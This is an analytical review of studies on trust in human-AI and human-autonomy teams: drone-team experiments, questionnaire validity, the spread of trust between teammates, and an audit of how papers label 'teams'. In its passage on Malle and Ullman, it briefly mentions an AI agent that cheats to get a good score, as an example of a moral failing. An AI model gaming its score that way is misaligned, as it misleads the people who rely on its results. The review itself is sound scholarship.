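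### Experiments on teams with an AI member

Georganta and Ulfert tested in two experiments whether an AI member lowers trust. In the first, 247 pairs of students, each with a designer and a software developer, planned a fitness app by text chat. Each person held information that the other needed. In some pairs, the designer believed that the developer was an AI, but it was actually another student. Developers in both kinds of pair practised writing in the factual style of a chatbot, so the main difference was what the researchers told people about their partner.

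Designers who thought they had an AI partner reported less cognition-based trust in it than designers with a human partner (3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.25). The difference in affect-based trust was smaller and not statistically significant. Trust in the team as a whole was 3.80 with an AI and 4.00 without, a difference just short of significance. In Georganta and Ulfert's statistical model, lower perceived trustworthiness explains the lower trust in the partner. But they also report a simple correlation of only 0.01 between team type and perceived trustworthiness, which makes that explanation look doubtful.

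Students who played the AI also trusted their partners less, at 3.57 compared with 3.85 for developers in all-human pairs. They knew their partners were human, so doubts about machines can't explain this difference. Perhaps designers treated a supposed AI more coldly, or perhaps playing a machine made students feel less like part of the team.

The second experiment added a marketing expert and had 318 participants in 106 teams of three. This time the researchers measured team trust with eight statements about "my team", including one about whether members were considerate of each other's feelings. They calculated the team's score by averaging only the designer's and marketing expert's answers, leaving out the developer, who played the AI in some teams.

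The study found no significant difference in team trust between teams with a supposed AI and all-human teams, with a correlation of −0.04 between team type and team trust. Trust in individual teammates predicted later team trust, with a correlation of 0.42, which fits the idea that team trust grows out of trust between members.

This experiment is not enough to conclude that a second human makes people trust an AI as much as a person. It had fewer teams than the first, and affect-based trust was somewhat lower in the supposed AI than in a human developer (3.21 compared with 3.44), though the gap could be due to chance. Designers may also have been thinking mainly of the marketing expert when they read the statement about feelings. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may have forgotten they were working with an AI, since it had no voice or body to remind them.

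The teams also may not have had a shared level of trust to measure. The designer and the marketing expert in the same team gave similar ratings of team trust, so the researchers averaged them. But only about 11% of the variation in ratings was between teams, which was not significantly above zero. Two people from different teams would have agreed almost as well, probably because most people gave high scores. The average may therefore reflect how people generally felt about the exercise more than anything particular to their team.

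The lack of a difference in team trust doesn't necessarily conflict with less favourable findings about AI teammates. *Let's Think Together!* reports that three-person teams with one or two AI members trusted the AI members less in an emergency response simulation. In an overview, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues write that adding an AI teammate often reduces trust, and that people's trust in AI tends to fall over time because they overestimate the AI at first. People can trust an AI member less and still trust the team, much as the navigator trusts a team whose photographer catches the pilot's mistakes.

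### How trust and distrust spread

Members also learn whom to trust by watching each other. *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin et al., 2025) examined how one human teammate affects another's trust in an AI. In the first study, an online experiment, people with work experience judged how trustworthy a disembodied AI was. The second was an incentivized observational study of how people behaved towards an embodied AI. In both, people's trust in the AI closely followed their human teammate's trust in it. The relationship disappeared when people thought the human teammate was less trustworthy.

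Teammates' opinions of the AI were linked, but the link disappeared when one had a low opinion of the other. This suggests that people treated a teammate's view of the AI as evidence and gave it less weight when they doubted that teammate. Two people who see the same machine do well or badly will often reach the same opinion of it without influencing each other, which is a particular concern in the observational study. But if that were the whole explanation, the link should have remained even when one doubted the other.

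Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. They asked about times when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. Here too, trust or distrust could spread faster when people found the teammate spreading it trustworthy. The interviews describe how people experienced this influence but can't measure its size.

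An AI member can therefore affect trust in the team whether or not it can trust anyone itself. If one program reports that another is unreliable, the photographer may start to doubt the second program without asking whether the first one holds beliefs. A machine's conduct can also affect trust among the other members. Nols and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's displays of vulnerability increased trust across the rest of the team.

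Because trust can spread between teammates, it is also harder to interpret agreement as a sign of shared trust. If a navigator and a photographer both rate the pilot at 5, they may have judged it separately, or one may have persuaded the other. Persuasion would make their agreement weaker evidence that the pilot deserves the rating. Researchers could ask for ratings before and after the two have talked. In Team A, the navigator and photographer rate their trust in each other at 5, but the photographer distrusts the pilot. The navigator could soon come to distrust the pilot too, or the photographer might come to trust it.

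## What experiments and questionnaires show about separateness

The case for treating trust in autonomy and trust in an autonomous teammate as two constructs has so far rested on hypothetical examples involving drones. A photographer who has worked with a real drone might hold two attitudes towards it or only one. Researchers can find out only by surveying many such people and examining how their answers correlate.

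### What would count as evidence

Two measures have discriminant validity if they assess different constructs. Suppose a researcher writes five statements about an autonomous pilot's choices, such as "The pilot will find a sensible way round bad weather", and five about its support, such as "The pilot will warn me about anything that could spoil my pictures". Many photographers then rate how much they agree with each statement.

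The researcher would probably start with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. If people hold two expectations, their answers about choices should be closely related to each other, as should their answers about support, but the two sets of answers should be less closely related. A model with two factors should also fit the answers better than a model with one.

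Two factors can still be so closely related that there is little point in separating them, so the researcher would also work out the correlation between people's total scores. Random error makes this correlation look lower than it really is, because people misread statements or tick boxes carelessly. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. With the reliability of both questionnaires, the researcher can correct for the error:

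Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.80:

0.72 / √(0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.87

A corrected correlation of 1 would mean that the questionnaires ranked people in the same order once measurement error was removed. At 0.87, each score leaves about a quarter of the variation in the other unexplained. Psychologists have no agreed cut-off for treating two constructs as separate. Some use 0.85 and others 0.90, and 0.87 is low enough only for the second.

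The number of people matters too. With 44 photographers, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation would run from about 0.65 to just over 1, so the researcher couldn't rule out a single construct. With 400, it would run from about 0.81 to 0.93. (Both ranges treat the reliabilities as exact, which they never are.)

Correlations can also mislead in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. If half the photographers worked with a drone that did everything well and half with one that did everything badly, the two scores would correlate because of the drones, even if every photographer kept the two expectations separate. Wording can have the opposite effect. If the statements about choices were all positive and the statements about support all negative, a researcher might find two factors that reflected only how people respond to negative statements.

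Psychologists also look for different causes and effects of the two kinds of trust. If the pilot starts choosing worse routes, photographers' scores for its choices should fall more than their scores for its support. The two scores should also predict different decisions, such as whether a photographer would send the drone out alone and whether she would want to work with it again.

### What the existing questionnaires assume

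No existing questionnaire was written for either candidate definition, so the nearest evidence comes from questionnaires with other purposes. One of the most widely used is the checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for trust between people and automation. They asked people for words they connected with trust and distrust, rather than starting from a definition of trust. They then studied which words people found similar and turned the results into 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system".

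Jian and colleagues also compared the words people used for trust in machines with those they used for trust in other people, and found them similar. This is weak evidence that trust is one attitude with different objects, because people may use the same words for different attitudes, as they do when they say they love a spouse and love a food.

Other researchers often alter the checklist to suit their own studies. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Even replacing "the system" with "my teammate", for example, could change how respondents interpret an item. They may think of lying when an item describes a teammate as deceptive, but of a confusing display when it describes a system that way.

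A questionnaire by Chancey and colleagues (2017) has separate questions about performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust in automation in Lee and See's account. Chancey's team took the questions from an older questionnaire about trust in computers, renaming "perceived reliability" as performance, "perceived understandability" as process and "faith" as purpose. The older questionnaire also had a part on personal attachment, which isn't one of Lee and See's bases but is the part closest to the bond that McAllister described between colleagues.

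Questionnaires adapted from Mayer and colleagues measure how willing people are to be vulnerable, for instance by giving the other party control or admitting a mistake to it. Researchers can ask the same questions about a person and a machine, and can easily compare the answers if people understand the questions the same way both times.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman wrote a questionnaire about trust in robots that separates performance trust (whether the robot is reliable and competent) from moral trust (whether it is ethical, transparent and benevolent). Respondents can mark a word as not applicable to the robot, whereas in the adapted questionnaires someone who thinks a robot can't be benevolent still has to rate its benevolence.

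| Questionnaire | Idea of trust behind it | What it leaves out for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Whatever people associate with trusting or distrusting automation | Any role in a team |
| Chancey and colleagues | Lee and See's performance, process and purpose | Support for a partner |
| Adapted from Mayer and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable to another party | Any separation of the machine's own choices from its support |
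| Malle and Ullman | Expectations of good performance and moral conduct | The same separation |

Malle and Ullman's two parts of trust, performance and morality, do not correspond to trust in autonomy and trust in a teammate, so they don't provide a ready-made test of that distinction. An AI agent that cheats to get a good score has made an unacceptable choice, which people may see as a moral failing rather than a lack of skill. A pilot that warns the photographer too late may have a weak sensor. Both candidate definitions involve skill, and people may bring moral judgements to both.

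*Measurement of Trust in Automation* also notes that many questionnaires mostly measure perceived trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues count as a cause of trust rather than trust itself. As the modest version of the sceptic's objection predicts, a researcher could therefore find two factors that reflect two beliefs about a pilot, even if the photographer's willingness to depend on it is a single thing.

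### Two questionnaires about one alarm

The most direct statistical comparison of trust questionnaires concerns automation. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) combined four experiments in which 129 students in total used a simple flight simulator. The students kept a target in place with a joystick while an imperfect alarm helped them watch for faults. They rated the alarm on both Jian's and Chancey's questionnaires.

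Scores on Chancey's and Jian's questionnaires were only weakly related. Performance, process and purpose formed separate factors in Chancey's questionnaire, while trust and distrust formed separate factors in Jian's. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, but the distrust factor predicted none of them. Trust and distrust also formed separate factors in Jian's questionnaire in a larger online experiment, in which 1,485 people watched trustworthy or untrustworthy AI.

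These results support the National Academies committee's view that researchers should measure distrust separately. Researchers commonly get a single score from Jian's questionnaire by reversing the distrust answers and adding them to the rest, but these results mean that score may combine two different things. However, the distrust statements are also the negatively worded ones, so their wording may explain some of the separation.

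The four experiments also show how much the choice of questionnaire can affect the results. In one, Jian's questionnaire showed that students doing three tasks at once trusted the alarm more than students doing two, but Chancey's questionnaire showed no such difference. In another, a harder joystick task lowered students' trust in the alarm's performance and process but not in its purpose, which supports treating purpose as a distinct factor.

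Both questionnaires asked about the same alarm, which did a fixed job and had no role in a team, so the "two distinct constructs" in the paper's title are not trust in autonomy and trust in a teammate. But if two questionnaires meant to measure trust in automation agree so weakly, then a weak correlation between a questionnaire about a pilot's choices and one about its support would be little evidence that those two kinds of trust are distinct. Researchers would first have to show that different measures of each construct agree with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity.

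### The drone experiment in full

In the 2019 drone experiment, McNeese and colleagues asked people about a human and a supposed machine in the same team. They recruited 44 people aged 18 to 36 for 22 teams. Each team completed two long sessions, one or two weeks apart. Each mission lasted up to 40 minutes and had 11 or 12 targets.

The researchers distinguished failures of automation from failures of autonomy. In an automation failure, a display that the pilot and photographer used stopped working properly, and the team had to share the missing information by text. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed, and the other two teammates had to keep sending it correct information. Teams overcame 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures, but only 41% of teams overcame the cyberattack.

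The definition of trust came from McAllister, and the questions came from Mayer and colleagues. Their ideas of trust overlap, but a navigator who is confident in the pilot's instructions could still want to watch the pilot closely. She would then trust it by McAllister's definition but score low on the questionnaire.

On five questions, people's answers about the pilot differed significantly from their answers about their human teammate:

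| Statement, in short | Pilot | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| I would not let this teammate influence issues that matter to me | 3.56 | 2.99 |
| I would give this teammate complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on this teammate | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would be comfortable giving this teammate a critical task I couldn't monitor | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| If someone questioned this teammate's motives, I would give it the benefit of the doubt | 3.21 | 3.76 |

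The meaning of these numbers depends on which end of the scale stands for agreement, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its description of the questionnaire makes 1 "strongly agree" and 5 "strongly disagree", while its results section makes 1 "strongly disagree". The researchers concluded that people trusted each other more than the machine, which follows only if the scale in the results section is correct. If the questionnaire description is correct, people trusted the machine more.

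The second scale is probably the right one. Members of high-performing teams lowered their score for "it felt like I was talking to a real person" from 2.76 to 2.34, and the researchers took this to mean that they had come to see the pilot more as a machine. That reading makes sense only if a lower score means less agreement.

If so, the widest gaps were on the questions about monitoring. People were much less comfortable giving the pilot a critical task they couldn't monitor, and wished more strongly that they could monitor it. The gap on the question about motives was the smallest of the five. This might suggest that people doubted the pilot's conduct more than its goodwill, but answers to single questions are noisy and the researchers didn't compare the gaps.

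The evidence that trust fell over time is also a little weaker than it first appears. The average score for trust in the pilot dropped from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. The researchers mistakenly call the overall effect of session significant, but its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.) The fall may well be real, since the evidence would be almost the same at 0.049.

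The link between trust and performance is less certain. The researchers sorted 20 of the teams into low, medium and high performers and found no significant overall difference in trust between the groups (p = 0.715). The groups did differ on six of the 25 questions, but five of these were about the human teammate. The only one about trust in the pilot asked whether people would tell the pilot about their mistakes. Low performers scored 3.31 on it, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, and only the low and medium groups clearly differed. Because the researchers tested so many questions and did not correct the follow-up tests for multiple comparisons, chance could easily have produced some of these results.

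The journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), repeats the main conclusions, including that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less. Neither version can establish whether low trust made teams perform badly or bad performance lowered their trust. A related paper reports that after every mission, people saw their team's score next to the average for earlier teams. Members of a weak team therefore knew they were doing badly when they filled in the questionnaire, which is a reason to suspect that bad performance lowered their trust.

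The experiment used one idea of trust to compare two trustees, a person and a supposed machine, so the difference in their scores doesn't mean that people placed a different kind of trust in the pilot. A navigator would probably give two human photographers different scores as well.

### Automation failures and autonomy failures

Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found that trust in the pilot was related to how well teams recovered from autonomy failures but not from automation failures. The pattern of messages between team members was related to recovery from both.

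This looks like evidence that people separated the teammate from the equipment. The photographer has good reason to doubt a pilot that misunderstands her, but no reason to blame it when her display breaks. However, the researchers measured trust only in the pilot, not in the displays. To show that trust in automation and trust in a teammate have different causes, they would also have needed to show that display failures lowered trust in the displays.

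The results also can't separate trust in autonomy from trust in a teammate, because an "autonomy failure" could affect both. In some of these failures the pilot took a wrong action, a reason to doubt its choices, and in others it gave its teammates wrong information, a reason to doubt its support. The researchers could have tested whether each kind of failure lowered a different sort of trust by analysing the two separately.

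Demir and colleagues come close to distinguishing the two constructs in words, but their analysis does not test whether people hold them as separate beliefs. They describe trust in an autonomous agent as a personal belief that it can achieve a common goal, and teammate trust as a shared belief that members will do their jobs and protect each other's interests. They add that trusting such an agent means trusting it as a team member as well as a machine.

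The participants' number and ages match those in the 2019 paper, so these appear to be the same 22 teams. Different analyses of the same people can be mistaken for separate confirmations. Demir and colleagues also describe a study by Grimm and colleagues that used a similar drone task. In that study, high-performing teams lost trust in their autonomous teammate, while low-performing teams' trust stayed about the same. This result fits poorly with the claim that all three groups lost trust, although good teams might reasonably lose trust in a pilot that keeps failing.

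### Saying "please" to a pilot

How people talk to a machine also reveals how they see it. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues looked at the text messages from what appears to be the same experiment. Two experimenters marked each message as it arrived. They counted a message as personifying the pilot if it called the pilot "he" or "she", asked about its feelings or used words such as "please" and "sorry", and as objectifying the pilot if it used "it" or "synthetic agent".

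Photographers at first agreed more strongly than navigators that they trusted the pilot. By the end, their trust had fallen and the two roles no longer differed clearly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers may have adjusted their trust more because they interacted with the pilot more. If so, trust in the same machine can develop differently depending on what each person needs from it, as one would expect of trust in a teammate. The result could equally mean that photographers saw more of the pilot's mistakes.

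Cohen and colleagues also thought that people personified the pilot less as their trust fell. But the overall tests found no significant change in either sort of language, and the apparent trends came from comparing individual missions. Personifying messages increased in the last mission, which included the cyberattack. People may well say "please" more often when they are trying to get an answer from a misbehaving pilot.

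The same group's fuller analysis, published in 2026, fits that explanation better. Personifying language did not correlate with trust in the pilot or with how human it seemed to people, but people who used more objectifying language tended to see the pilot as less trustworthy and less human. Neither kind of language was related to team performance. The researchers suggest that people personify machines partly to make communication easier.

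A photographer who writes "please" may therefore be treating the pilot as a teammate in conversation without trusting it any more than someone who doesn't. This is some evidence that social treatment and trust can vary independently, consistent with the earlier distinction between teammate-likeness and trust. The two are not fully separate, however, because objectifying language is linked to lower trust.

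### An experiment with two trust questionnaires

A study of 42 people in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 2024 proceedings came closer to the needed comparison. It set out separate hypotheses about trust in automation and trust in teammates. It measured the first with Jian's 12 statements and the second with 25 questions adapted from Mayer's work. The participants worked in 21 teams, all flying the same kind of simulated drone. In some teams, the pilot was a real computer program, and in the others it was a trained experimenter.

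The researchers tried to predict a single trust score from mission events such as alarms, turns and changes in height. They used entropy, a number that rises as a system's behaviour becomes more varied, to measure how much each part of the system was changing. The same people answered both questionnaires, so the researchers could have reported how closely the answers were related, but they did not.

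In their first model, having a computer pilot was associated with a lower trust score. The model accounted for about 91% of the variation between teams, but it used 11 predictors for only 20 teams (the researchers had removed one team as an outlier). With so many predictors for so few teams, a model can fit almost any data. Several predictors also overlapped so heavily that the model couldn't reliably separate their effects.

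The researchers then merged the overlapping predictors into three. The new model accounted for only 25% of the variation and was not significant overall (p = 0.191). One merged predictor was only just significant, and higher values of it went with more trust, but it combined having a computer pilot with alarms, turns and other events. The two models therefore give opposite results on whether people trusted the computer pilot less, and neither shows whether trust in automation differs from trust in a teammate.

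Another study in the society's proceedings, *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, evaluated how sensitive existing trust surveys are in these teams. A survey is sensitive if its scores change when trust does. But a sensitive survey could still merge two constructs, because a change in its score might not show which one had changed. The society also published a *Corrigendum to "Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming"* (2025), which anyone using the study's results should also read.

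Other researchers are writing new measures. Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams*, argue that teams with machine members need their own measures of team trust, especially when they include more than one person and one machine. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) develops a scale for trust in a whole team and models how it depends on trust in each agent. Both address who is being trusted, but a scale that separates trust in the pilot from trust in the team can still treat trust in the pilot as a single construct.

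### Which studies are about teams

Only people who have had a teammate can provide evidence about trust in a teammate. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, checked how reliable the labels in this literature are. They collected 419 records of papers on human-AI teaming and related work, chose 86 to read in full, and recorded who worked with whom, who had authority and what the AI did.

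Based on titles, abstracts and other details, 74 of the 86 papers looked like core evidence, meaning studies of people working with an AI in an arrangement the reader could identify. After reading the 74 in full, Shi and colleagues removed 36 from the core evidence. Some were reviews or theory, some only helped explain a mechanism, and eight didn't describe the arrangement clearly enough to identify it. They also added four papers that had looked marginal.

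Readers could not reliably tell from the word "team" what participants had done. Of 27 papers about one person and one AI, 14 described their outcomes in terms such as teamwork or coordination, as did 20 of 23 papers about several people working as peers. In one of the audit's examples, endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI advice. In another, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams. Combining these two kinds of study would mix trust in an AI adviser with trust among people who have to coordinate with each other while working with an AI.

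One person and one AI can be a team under Tielman and colleagues' looser definition, so the 14 papers were not necessarily wrong to use the word. Shi and colleagues see a problem when a reviewer combines these papers with the others. They recommend that every study of trust specify whether it means trust in the AI, in human teammates, in the mixed team or in the organisation that uses the AI. Otherwise, a navigator's answer about "the team" could be treated as evidence about the pilot.

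Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see what the AI produced. This visibility especially affects trust in a teammate. If the AI pilot's warning about cloud appears only on the navigator's screen, the photographer may reasonably think the pilot never warns anyone.

Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover varied arrangements, not to represent the field, so the audit doesn't show how common these problems are. Categorizing the papers also took some judgement. Before resolving their differences, one pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in nine of 16 papers, and another pair agreed in seven of 15. These disagreements make the exact totals less certain, but they also support the audit's point that the papers often don't make the arrangement clear.

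Language models did no better at sorting the papers without the full texts. Four runs using two models all agreed on whether 53 of the papers counted as core evidence, but 17 of those 53 decisions (32%) differed from the decisions made after reading the full papers. A researcher who used AI to collect studies of trust in teammates could therefore get consistent answers, about a third of which were wrong.

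*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reports a well-controlled experiment that illustrates the problem. Thirty-one people each guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire while an AI agent recommended routes. The agent looked human or machine-like, and its military rank was below, equal to or above the participant's, but its error rates were the same in every condition. People accepted more recommendations from human-like and lower-ranked agents, and the researchers counted each acceptance as trust.

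Since the agents were equally accurate, something other than skill affected people's decisions. It might have been trust in a teammate, but a person can accept a subordinate's suggestion because doing so leaves her in charge. Accepting a recommendation is also compliance, which is different from trust. An experiment like this can show that social details matter, but not whether they affect a separate kind of trust.

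### The test nobody has run

No published study appears to have tested trust in autonomy and trust in an autonomous teammate against each other. The studies above separate trust from distrust, compare human and machine trustees, or distinguish failures of displays from failures of a pilot. None surveys the same people about both a machine's own choices and the support it gives them, and then checks whether the answers form two constructs.

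A good test could assign each photographer one of the four imagined drones, so that good choices and good support didn't always come together. But if researchers asked only about routes and warnings and found two factors, a sceptic could still say that people were simply rating two tasks.

The researchers would therefore need questions about several tasks of each sort. For tasks that need no partner, they could ask about choosing a route, managing fuel and picking a landing site. For tasks that do, they could ask about giving warnings, keeping to the photographer's pace and noticing when she is overloaded. The table gives invented correlations, corrected for measurement error, for three possible results.

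| Result | Between tasks of the same sort | Between tasks of different sorts | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | Two constructs |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | One general trust |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | Mostly separate expectations about each task |

Result A would show that people group the tasks as the two candidate definitions do, and that landing and navigation belong together in a way that landing and warnings don't. Result B would favour the sceptic. Result C would be a problem for both sides, because neither one trust score nor two could sum up what a photographer expects of her pilot. It would, however, fit Johnson and Bradshaw's view that trust is specific to each dependency.

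Even with result A, people might hold two sets of beliefs but form only one willingness to depend on the drone. To check this, the researchers could let each photographer decide at the end whether to send the drone alone to map a flood and whether to fly with it again as a partner. If a single willingness lay behind both decisions, photographers who said yes to one would usually say yes to the other, whatever they thought of the drone's routes and warnings. If there were two, photographers whose drone chose well but supported them badly would tend to send it to the flood and ask for a different partner.
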